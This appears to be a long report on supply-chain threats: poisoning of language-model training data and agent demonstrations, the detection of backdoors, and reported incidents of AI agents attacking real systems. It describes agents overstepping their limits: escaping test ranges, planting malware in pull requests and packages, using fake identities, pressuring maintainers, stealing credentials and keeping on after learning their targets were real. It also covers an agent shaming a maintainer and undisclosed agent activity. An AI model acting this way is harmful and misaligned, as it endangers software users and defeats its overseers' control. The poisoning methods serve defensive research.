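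People also use "poisoning" for false text that a system finds while it is working. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who published a web page with a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the writer in first place. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app repeated the claim. Developers don't normally retrain and release a model within a day, so Gemini almost certainly found the page by searching the web. Taking the page down would probably fix that error, but it wouldn't fix a model that had learned the claim in training.

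### 250 documents

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, developers use much smaller sets of chosen examples to teach it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. Fine-tuning means training an existing model on further examples.

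Researchers used to describe the threat to pretraining as the percentage of training text an attacker would need to control. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which controlling 0.1% of the text was enough to plant backdoors. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the 2025 paper. Larger models need more training text, so they would be harder to poison if the required percentage stayed the same.

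Souly and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the percentage of poisoned documents in the training data matters. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard estimate of the most efficient amount. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and dataset, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They ran every version three times, producing 72 models.

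The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase passed 200 at every model size by the end of training.

The 13-billion-parameter model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but the same 250 documents worked on both. They average 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens the largest model read. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which would make up for the extra clean text.

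The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a request contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a similar result.

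### From gibberish to harmful actions

The press has reported this finding in a stronger form. The summary of Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, says that fewer than 300 poisoned files can "mislead" a language model. In the pretraining experiments, though, the 250 documents only made models write nonsense. A booking agent with that backdoor would stop working whenever the trigger appeared in its input, which could lose the company sales, but it wouldn't send a traveller's card number to a thief.

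Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they say that they have not demonstrated a complete attack. In a related experiment, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. Their largest model was also far smaller than today's frontier models. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) has since found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on how far its training has progressed as well as on its size. The "near-constant" number of poisoned documents fits the models Souly and colleagues tested, but it may not hold for much larger ones.

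Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining data can affect an agent's actions. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens that included poisoned documents. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. This post-training included safety training and reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for completing tasks. They then checked whether the backdoor's trigger made the agent issue a command to download and run an attacker's program.

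When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the backdoor survived. With one kind of trigger, the share of test prompts on which the agent issued the command rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With another kind, the largest model issued the command on 10.5% of prompts. A prompt counted if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

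However, 0.1% of the text in this experiment was about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the less effective trigger. The backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% for the matching model trained on the full amount. These smaller tests used one run each, and an intermediate amount did slightly worse than 2,500 documents, so the exact figure is unreliable. Still, the backdoor rarely produced the harmful action, even with ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish.

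| Experiment | Stage poisoned | Hidden behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | pretraining | gibberish | 100 | failed |
| Souly and colleagues | pretraining | gibberish | 250 | worked at every size |
| Hu and colleagues | pretraining, then clean post-training | run an attacker's program | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues | pretraining, then clean post-training | run an attacker's program | about 500,000 | 10.5% or 92.7% of prompts, depending on the trigger |

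The requirement in the last row could be a fixed number of documents or a fixed percentage of the corpus, and the difference matters a great deal for larger corpora. A corpus of ten trillion tokens is 100 times as large as the one Hu and colleagues used. Poisoning it would take about 50 million documents of the same length if the requirement is a percentage, but still only 500,000 if it is a number. Hu and colleagues can't tell which it is because they trained all their models on the same amount of text. They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, based on the trend from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. That is a long extrapolation from three sizes, but vulnerability rose steeply with size.

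*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite trend for a different kind of poison. Slanted comments in public web discussions could make a model prefer one of two rival names, but teaching the model to follow instructions removed much of the effect. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%.

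Both results could be right. A general preference can show up in any answer, so ordinary post-training has many chances to change it. A backdoor stays inactive unless the trigger appears, and clean data doesn't contain the trigger. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study cited by Souly and colleagues, fits this explanation. It found that backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, although those backdoors were added after pretraining. If the explanation is correct, developers should worry less about slanted opinions from the web than about hidden behaviours that their training never triggers.

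### Poisoned demonstrations

Developers often train agents on demonstrations, which are step-by-step recordings of a person or another agent doing a task. These datasets are much smaller than a pretraining corpus, so each example has more influence. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied three methods an attacker could use to plant a backdoor in an agent through this training in *Malice in Agentland*. In the main experiments, the backdoor made the agent send a user's private information to an outside server. They tested it in simulated customer service, where the agent uses a shop's or airline's tools, and on a set of realistic websites. All three methods succeeded more than 80% of the time.

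The simplest route is to supply some of the demonstrations. In the customer-service test, which used about 4,000 clean examples, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 produced the harmful action in about 1% of tasks, and 100 produced it in 97%. In the website test, which used a much larger dataset, 225 poisoned examples were the fewest that had any effect, and with 454 the attack succeeded 99% of the time.

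An attacker can also publish a model that already has a backdoor and wait for others to build on it. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models on thousands of clean examples, as a careful company might. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time on customer service tasks and every time on the website tasks. The test conditions favored the attacker, since a quarter to a half of the data used to plant the backdoor was poisoned.

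The third route requires control of a website or tool, but not access to the dataset or the model. To save money, developers let a capable "teacher" agent explore websites and tools, then train a cheaper agent on recordings of what it did. An attacker who controls one of those websites or tools can plant instructions there. If the teacher follows them, the cheaper agent learns from the recording to follow them too. After this training, the planted instructions worked on the cheaper agent in 100% of customer-service tasks and 92% of website tasks, compared with 17% and 41% without the training.

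A company testing one of these agents would have had little reason to reject it. Most of the demonstrations were good, so the poisoned agents did their ordinary work better than the original models. In one test, Boisvert and colleagues trained a poisoned agent further, using reinforcement learning on clean customer-service tasks. Its success rate rose from 35% to 45%, and the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. The rewards depended only on whether the agent finished the task, and a backdoored agent can leak a customer's address and still process the refund.

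These agents were fairly weak by current standards. Even the largest, with 32 billion parameters, completed only about half of its customer-service tasks. The attack also relied on a tool that could send data to an address of the attacker's choice. The travel company could withhold such a tool from its agent, but Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead target an action the agent is allowed to take, such as sending email.

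Coding agents seem harder to poison than chatbots. Syros and colleagues planted backdoors that worked up to 96.2% of the time, but their method needed an extra stage of training to preserve the agent's performance. They expect this obstacle to shrink as coding agents and openly published models improve. An attacker using this method has to publish the finished model and persuade people to use it. Some of the backdoored models in the experiments scored higher than the clean version on standard tests, which would help the attacker attract users.

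### Finding the poison

The obvious time to look for poison in the data is before training starts. The experiments on pretraining mostly skip developers' usual filtering, because they add poison to a corpus that is already prepared. Filtering would remove some of a real attacker's documents. However, Hu and colleagues cite the work on computational propaganda as evidence that planted text can get through a realistic collection process.

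If a small amount of poison is enough, a filter has to catch nearly all of it. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to work. If the same holds for an attacker who posts 250, a filter that removes 60% of them would stop the attack. If the attacker posts 2,500, the filter has to remove 96%, and for 25,000 it has to remove 99.6%. Posting more documents takes little effort, though it gives the developer more chances to notice a pattern.

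Boisvert and colleagues tested four off-the-shelf safety models as filters for their demonstrations. When the attacker had supplied the examples directly, none caught more than 8% of the poisoned ones. The filter that caught the most in customer service also flagged 52% of the clean examples, apparently because the conversations contained addresses and card details. One filter caught 69% of the poisoned recordings from compromised websites with no false alarms, but more than 370 would have remained. In their other website test, 225 poisoned examples had been enough to have some effect.

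False alarms matter less for training data than for code or skills. A developer with trillions of tokens can throw away a suspicious document without checking whether it was harmless. Strict filters are therefore more practical for pretraining than for a set of a few thousand demonstrations, where losing half the data would hurt.

Even a strict filter can miss poisoned data if no single example looks suspicious. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) reprints the summary of a study in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. In one particular situation, the model adopted the goals of the murderous Terminator from the first film. None of the training examples taught this behavior, which the model inferred from what it already knew. The researchers warn that filtering suspicious data may not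 prevent such results.

Attempts to detect backdoors after training have had mixed results. Boisvert and colleagues tested a detector that compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and then monitors for unusual activity. It flagged every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all of the harmless website tasks, which made it unusable. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the examples they used to teach the detector what normal activity looks like, and a company with better examples might get better results.

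Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Researchers made a backdoor by directly editing a few parts of a model, without poisoned data, and frontier AI agents could identify the unusual edits. Such edits are concentrated in one place, but training on poisoned examples changes weights throughout the model, so the same search may not find a backdoor made that way.

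Hu and colleagues conclude that developers can't guarantee clean data and that checking an agent's actions is more practical. A backdoored model has to act to cause harm, and software outside the model can block the action or ask a person to approve it. The bank's limit on the travel agent's card would work the same way whether the fault lay in a package, a skill or the weights. It wouldn't help with harm that looks like normal work, such as quietly favouring one hotel chain, because the agent would still be spending money only on hotels, as intended.

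### Who could supply poisoned data

Anyone who writes on the web can contribute to pretraining data without first gaining a developer's trust. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Nicholas Carlini and others argued that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that developers take from Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset, and more than the 0.1% that Hu and colleagues used. This is an estimate of what is possible, though, and such a large change might attract attention. These attackers are outsiders, and the effects of their changes would have to survive everything the developer does after pretraining to appear in the finished agent.

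People who publish datasets and models have more influence. A developer who downloads a set of demonstrations from Hugging Face relies on its owner much as a programmer relies on the owner of an npm package. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft article (Minnich, Eliahu et al., 2026), warns that poisoned datasets and models can both let an attacker run code on a user's computer. The owner of a popular dataset could behave well for years and then add 100 bad examples to a new version. A user who checked only how well the resulting agent performed would probably be satisfied with it.

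Paid annotators write or judge many of the examples that developers use in post-training. Souly and colleagues note that developers often hire outside contractors to do this and that an attacker could join them, but they say researchers have studied this route less. It looks feasible, since someone who wrote ten demonstrations a day would finish 100 in two working weeks. But a large developer can give the same task to several people, compare their answers and limit how much of the dataset comes from any one person. Annotators are insiders in a narrow sense, because the company has knowingly given them a small amount of control over the model.

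Employees who prepare training data have the most control. They may be able to choose sources, change the filters or add examples after the last check. They also know what the checks detect, which an outsider has to guess. Some could edit the weights directly. But a company knows who its employees are, can record what they change and can require a second person to approve it. Most open-source projects can't do all of this.

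The people with the easiest access to training data therefore have the least influence over the finished model. Post-training data is the better target for an insider because poisoning it requires few examples, and less training follows that might weaken the effect.

### The public record

In January 2026 a group launched Poison Fountain, a campaign to damage AI models through their training data. According to Futurism, the group asks website owners to hide links that lead AI companies' web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) to a nearly endless supply of bad data. The data is code with logic errors and other bugs. On its website, the group calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

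A single unnamed source told the news site The Register that the group's members work for major US AI companies. The source has an interest in making the campaign sound important, and Futurism only repeats the claim. If it is true, the members could do something much more serious than what they have announced. Either way, they are acting as outsiders in this campaign, because it works through public web pages and doesn't use anyone's authority inside a company.

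It is unclear how many websites have joined. One sign of interest is *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for forum software that inserts the hidden links. By default, it also adds a request that crawlers not collect the poisoned pages, so the bad data mainly reaches companies that ignore such requests. This makes the add-on closer to a defence against unwanted copying than to the sabotage the campaign calls for.

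The experiments with 250 documents don't show whether Poison Fountain is likely to succeed. Those documents trained the models to respond to a rare trigger, and nothing else in the data contradicted that response, whereas all the working code in the corpus counteracts buggy code. Developers can also run code or test it automatically, so much of the bad code is easier to remove than a false sentence. The campaign may waste some of the developers' time without making any model noticeably worse.

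A wider protest movement has formed around the same idea. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that r/poison, a Reddit group, gained 46,000 followers between January and August. Such groups once got the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. As with the hot dogs, a search summary draws on pages retrieved at the time of the search, so this doesn't show that anyone changed a model through its training. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes data poisoning as both a protest and a real security concern, and warns of a large risk of collateral damage.

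Staff sabotage of model training has been reported at least once. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research team's models. It said its commercial models were unaffected. The company did not describe this as data poisoning, and disrupting a colleague's experiments is very different from planting a behaviour that reaches customers. But the case shows that someone with legitimate access to model training can misuse it.

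Nobody has a reliable count of poisoning attacks. The security company Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* found no figure for how often they happen in any of the surveys and analysts' reports it checked. It mentions that in May 2026 researchers found malware in the top trending model repository on Hugging Face. Malware in a repository is planted code, which scanners can look for, and finding it isn't evidence that anyone had poisoned the model's weights.

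### How much to worry

In the most alarming scenario, an attacker gives a powerful AI system a secret loyalty. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes a malicious actor who uses poisoned data to make advanced systems help them seize power. Forethought, a research organisation, presents the paper as a rough note and says it is less confident than usual in the conclusions. No experiment described here comes close to this scenario. Most of the backdoors that researchers have planted trigger one simple action, and Hu and colleagues say it is an open question whether more flexible behaviour would last as well.

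Sceptics can also point out that attackers have easier options. The people who hijacked LiteLLM and Mastra got what they wanted within hours. Ordinary thieves have little reason to poison pretraining data instead, because they would have to wait months for a model to appear, couldn't be sure that the developer had used the data, and would then need a way to put the trigger in front of the right agent.

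Those obstacles matter less to a government or a patient insider. The absence of known cases is weak evidence that neither has planted a backdoor, because one that worked would stay inactive until its owner used it, and the victim might then mistake the result for an ordinary model error.

The risk differs most between organisations that rent a model and those that train one. If the travel company uses a large developer's model over the internet, the developer controls the training data, and a malicious package is a more likely threat than poisoned data. If the company saves money by downloading a stranger's model and fine-tuning it on a stranger's demonstrations, it is exposed to two of the attacks that worked in *Malice in Agentland*, and clean test results would not be good evidence that the model is safe. It could reduce that exposure by getting the model from its original developer and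 recording its own demonstrations on websites and tools it controls.

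## AI agents as contributors

An AI agent can also be the contributor. Agents now open GitHub accounts, propose changes and answer reviewers' questions, and a maintainer who sees only a username often can't tell whether the contributor is a person. In July 2026 an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, although nobody had told it to attack one.

### The AI Security Institute's test

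The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. For some tests it uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network where an agent has to break in and find a protected piece of data. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran seven models on two of these ranges, in 122 runs. In 10 runs the agent left the simulation and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026) counts 19 such actions.

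| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours, according to Gooding in *UK Cyber Test*. Mythos 5 searched the internet for terms related to the simulated network and, by coincidence, found real developers and a real project, a network scanner called myNetwork. It wrongly concluded that the simulated network would install myNetwork's next update and that malicious code in the project would therefore give it access. It then opened a pull request that fixed a bug and contained malware, vouched for the code under invented identities, and pressed the maintainer to accept it.

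Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas with no role in the project, caught the malicious pull request. Reuters (2026) reports that he had been looking for projects to help with because more than 20 internship applications had failed and he wanted a better GitHub profile. He posted a warning that the pull request contained malware. The agent's replies, which Demir assumed throughout were written by a human, were detailed enough to make him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He checked with Claude, a chatbot from the company that made the agent's model, and it supported his suspicion. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons".

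AISI found out separately on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour it had stopped every run. Nobody had been monitoring the agents' actions in real time. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### How much the test conditions explain

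AISI had made this behaviour easier in several ways. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous behaviour, and deliberately given the agents open internet access. It does this to measure the most a model can do, and the public doesn't get the models in that form. The agents did not break out of a secure environment, and their instructions did not forbid deceiving people. In the two most serious runs, an error in the prompt also ruled out the intended way into the network, which left the agent with few legitimate options.

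Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. Schneier (2026) read the published prompt and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any.

Schneier is right about the prompt, but most human testers would not need a rule telling them to leave strangers alone. The faulty prompt also doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI saw the same kind of behaviour in some runs where the agent had correct instructions. The model seems to have mattered as well as the conditions, since GPT-5.6 Sol also had internet access and no classifiers but went out of bounds in one of 35 runs, compared with nine of 43 for Mythos 5.

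Testing without filters also reflects real use more closely for Mythos 5 than for most models. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5 ships without the classifiers built into the generally available Fable 5, and that Anthropic offers it only to invited organisations doing defensive security work.

The agent's beliefs are harder to establish. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent's written reasoning sometimes suggested that it recognised the real world and sometimes that it thought everything was part of the test. AISI called the picture mixed in August, and both AISI and Anthropic published further analyses on 23 October. Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 kept attacking even after receiving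 notice that its targets were real. Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment" and said that newer models began the same attack far less often in replays.

The agent's beliefs would have made no difference to myNetwork's users if the maintainer had accepted the code, but they matter for predicting what agents will do elsewhere. An agent that mistook a real project for part of an exercise might be safe in ordinary work, where there is no exercise, but one that disregards evidence of harm could be dangerous whenever its task becomes difficult. The October findings make the second explanation more likely, though they come from a model instructed to attack something. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

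### Packages on PyPI and RubyGems

An agent doesn't need a maintainer's approval if it publishes its own package. Mythos 5 did this during a different security exercise, run by Anthropic. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. It registered an account on PyPI and published three versions of a malicious package, which 15 real systems installed. One of these was a security company's automated scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The scanner leaked credentials that the model used to get into the company's database. According to Willison, other automated scanners got the package removed after about an hour.

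Anthropic first described this as an operational failure, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later said it should not have based such strong claims about the model's beliefs on what it wrote. Its researchers restarted the model from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the network was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

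Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, including this one, in which its models had got into other people's systems. All four happened in security exercises from the same outside supplier. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when the model isn't being instructed to carry out a cyberattack.

The agents that flooded RubyGems, the package registry for the Ruby programming language, apparently had no such instruction. They submitted more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May 2026, and the registry stopped accepting new users for four days. Security companies could not work out the packages' purpose at the time, because many of them only fetched public documents from UK local government websites.

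Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attribute the packages to OpenAI's agents. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, but this is weak evidence because anyone could have chosen those names. Better evidence is that the agents worked in the same way as a group that had taken over a German wiki, and OpenAI has confirmed that the agents in that group were its own. A later batch of packages, in June, sought 49 of the same files as the wiki group. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its agents used RubyGems, saying they did so "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information" (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*).

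The agents' tasks may have been benign, but Kitts and colleagues found that the agents also tried to steal users' access keys through a previously unreported flaw. The researchers could study only the public packages, so they don't know whether this worked. Their contacts in the RubyGems community said OpenAI had never told the registry that it was responsible. Willison commented that OpenAI had either failed to find the attack in its own records or found it and kept quiet, and that both would be bad.

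All of these agents were outsiders, and unlike Jia Tan, they did not try to earn trust slowly. Mythos 5 put its malware into a pull request within a day and a half of starting.

### Offers of help from agents

Other agents have submitted ordinary contributions. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) is by a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting package downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 he noticed agents proposing changes entirely on their own, and he thought the release of OpenClaw two weeks earlier had increased their number. Matplotlib already required any new code to have a human behind it who could show that they understood it. When he closed a proposal from an agent called MJ Rathbun under this policy, the agent published an article attacking his character.

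After a matplotlib maintainer routinely refused a code change from an AI agent, the agent published an article that he took as an attempt to shame him into accepting it. Nobody has said that the code was malicious, and the agent's operator, unknown at first, later came forward. But public pressure on an unpaid maintainer also helped Tan get control of xz. Applying that pressure took several accounts and some patience, while in matplotlib's case one agent did it.

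Most AI-written contributions are probably meant to improve the contributor's CV, not to compromise software. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, calls accepted contributions "a kind of currency", because recruiters look at them. He suspects that many people now ask Claude to find projects, find problems in them and write the fixes, without using or caring about the software. He mentions one contributor whose account had been almost inactive from late 2018 until a couple of weeks earlier.

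Maintainers have begun to restrict access. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* reports that the curl project, which maintains a widely used data transfer tool, stopped paying people who report security flaws. GitHub's new limits on who can open pull requests might have kept Mythos 5 out of myNetwork. But Demir was also a stranger trying to improve his CV, and myNetwork might never have received his warning if it had closed its discussions to strangers.

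### What a good record is worth

A long record of useful patches shows that a volunteer is competent and was willing to spend many evenings on somebody else's software. That effort makes the record persuasive, because few people with bad intentions would put in so much. If an agent can produce the same patches with little work from its owner, the record is still evidence of competence but only weak evidence of commitment. For example, an agent could earn LangChain's "trusted-contributor" label in an afternoon if reviewers kept up with its patches.

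An agent's record also predicts less about its future behaviour than a person's does. A person who has been honest for two years has habits and a reputation to lose, whereas an agent's good behaviour over the same period depends partly on its instructions, which its owner can change in a minute. The owner can also switch to another model without anyone on the project noticing. A volunteer with a genuine record may start letting an agent use their account, and the project will go on trusting the account because of work the agent didn't do.

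If an agent had written all of Tan's patches, the insider would still have been whoever was directing the agent. A harder case is an agent that gets permission to merge changes and then, like Mythos 5, does harm that its operator never asked for, because the project would then have a malicious maintainer even though no person intended the harm.

A maintainer could respond by asking for things that are harder for agents to supply, such as a video call, a meeting at a conference or an employer who will vouch for the contributor. This would make trust hard to earn again, but it has the drawbacks of any identity check, and a government could send a real person to the conference and let agents write the patches.

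### Whether infiltration will become common

The xz attack took years of skilled work. Agents reduce the time and skill such work requires, so many more people seem likely to attempt similar attacks. The security researcher Piergiorgio Ladisa told Reuters that agents could "dramatically increase the scale" of attempts to trick maintainers.

Labour costs were a smaller barrier than this argument implies. Tan's roughly 500 patches work out at about 18 a month. Even if that took one programmer working full time, at a hypothetical salary of $150,000 a year, the total over 2.4 years would be $360,000. An intelligence agency could easily afford that, but it would be a poor gamble for an ordinary thief. Cheap labour would therefore make little difference to states but a large difference to criminals. It would make no difference to attacks on many small packages, since event-stream's attacker got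 full control just by offering to help.

It is less certain that agents can already do this work. They can write plausible fixes, and Mythos 5's pull request included a real one. But maintainers complain mainly about low quality, and rejected proposals don't earn trust. No public case shows an agent keeping up one convincing identity for years. The need to do so may be a small obstacle, because the agent doesn't have to run continuously. A person could start it once a day with notes on what it had said before, and take over important conversations.

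Agents can't shorten the wait, however, because a maintainer who wants to know someone for two years before sharing control will still take two years. They do let an attacker wait in many projects at once. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 100 attempts would give an 87% chance of getting into at least one project. Real attempts would not be independent, because one person's agents tend to write alike and use similar methods. These similarities are partly how Kitts and colleagues recognised OpenAI's agents, and they mean that discovering one agent could expose many of the others.

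If useful patches become plentiful, sensible maintainers will also give them less weight as evidence. Matplotlib's policy already does this. Collin shared control of xz because he was short of help, and a maintainer whose own agent can fix bugs and update translations needs less help from strangers.

AI agents may not relieve maintainers of the work they most need help with. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports a warning from writers at the ACM, a society for computing professionals, that coding tools add review work for maintainers while many projects lack reliable funding for maintenance. An exhausted maintainer in 2026 is therefore more likely to want help approving patches than writing them, and the authority to approve changes is what an infiltrator wants.

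AI agents may make it easier to infiltrate a project, but they presumably also make it easier to steal a maintainer's password. The number of patient infiltration attempts will therefore probably rise, but their share of all attacks may not. The lack of known cases today is poor evidence that nobody has started, because someone as patient as Tan who set an agent to work in February 2026 would not plant a flaw until June 2028.

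### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers. Demir used one to check his judgement when two accounts told him he was wrong. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that supports open-source security, reports that a review assisted by Claude Opus 4.7 found a real flaw in one of the most widely used Ruby packages.

Defenders also gain an advantage over a patient attacker as time passes. A planted flaw has to stay in public code until somebody uses it, and each new model gives defenders another chance to find it. A flaw that no model could detect in 2026 may be easy to find with one released in 2028. This advantage doesn't apply against a thief who needs a malicious release to stay available for only three hours.

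The companies that run the models can help stop attacks but can do little about infiltration. Anthropic says that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked its three main incidents, in which the model openly attacked systems. An agent doing Tan's first two years of work would fix bugs and translate menus, which no filter should block. The attacker could then write the malicious part by hand or use a model with published weights on a private computer.

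Attackers keep one large advantage because they need only one neglected project, while defenders have to look after all of them. Models can flag possible problems in every package on a registry, but a person still has to decide which ones are real. Alpha-Omega says that maintainers are already overwhelmed by AI-generated security reports that don't hold up, and that each one wastes a maintainer's day. Popular projects with paid staff can sort through these reports and will probably gain more from AI than their attackers do. A package with one tired volunteer may end up worse off unless someone else checks the reports. Ruby Central, the organisation behind RubyGems, is hiring a small team of security engineers to run AI-assisted reviews of the most critical Ruby packages and verify the findings before maintainers have to deal with them.

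## What code review can detect

The engineers Ruby Central is hiring will read code and decide whether it is safe, but they can't know what its author intended. The code often gives no sign of whether someone planted a flaw on purpose or made an honest mistake.

### Mistake or sabotage

Heartbleed, one of the most serious flaws ever found in open-source code, was apparently an honest mistake. It was in OpenSSL, a library that a large share of websites use to encrypt connections. Robin Seggelmann, a doctoral student, left out a length check in a feature he contributed. The OpenSSL developer who reviewed the feature missed the error, and the project released the feature in March 2012. For the next two years, anyone on the internet could read pieces of a vulnerable server's memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. Researchers at Google and the security company Codenomicon found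 the flaw independently in 2014. Seggelmann said he had made a mistake, and no evidence has emerged to contradict him.

In November 2003 an intruder tried to plant a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel's developers kept the official code in one place and a second copy on another server, for people who preferred different software. The intruder broke into the second server and added two lines that would have let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, but could have passed for a typing error. An automatic comparison of the two copies caught the change because it was missing from the official records. The lines never reached the official kernel, and nobody has publicly identified the intruder.

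The break-in made the purpose of the two lines obvious. If a regular contributor had sent them in a patch, a careful reviewer could still have rejected them, but the contributor could have apologised for a mistake and kept contributing.

Jia Tan's change to libarchive, a library for reading and writing archive files, is harder to classify. According to an Ars Technica passage reprinted in Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024), Tan replaced a function in 2021 with a version that programmers had long known to be less secure. Nobody noticed at the time. Tan may have wanted to weaken the program, or to test how closely anyone was reading, but careless newcomers make changes like this too. The main reason to suspect this one is that Tan added a backdoor to xz more than two years later.

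libarchive's developers put the safer function back after the xz backdoor came to light. They didn't need to settle the question of intent first, because a flaw endangers users in the same way whatever its author meant, and the repair is the same.

What to do after repairing the flaw depends on whether it was deliberate. If it was a mistake, it makes sense to look for similar mistakes elsewhere. If somebody planted it, all of that person's other work needs another look, including changes that seemed fine. Users should then also check for break-ins dating back to the release that introduced the flaw, because at least one person has known about it since then.

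### The "hypocrite commits" study

In August 2020, two researchers at the University of Minnesota, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, tested whether Linux kernel developers would accept planted flaws. They wrote small patches that each fixed a minor problem but introduced a new bug, and called them "hypocrite commits". They sent the patches from two Gmail accounts under false names. The University of Minnesota's *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* says the buggy patches stayed in emails and never entered any version of Linux.

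The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, accepted their paper. After a public controversy, its program committee examined the five patches and published its findings in a statement (IEEE S&P, 2021). One patch was unrelated to the study, and the researchers had accidentally sent it from the wrong account. Another was valid, and the kernel developers accepted it. The researchers had tried to put a bug in this patch but failed, according to the Linux news site LWN, as quoted by destinyland in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. The other three contained real bugs, and the kernel developers rejected all of them.

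The study's three rejected patches are too few to show whether kernel review works, although some people took the study as proof that it doesn't and others took the rejections as proof that it does. Even if the developers normally accepted half of such patches, they would reject all three one time in eight.

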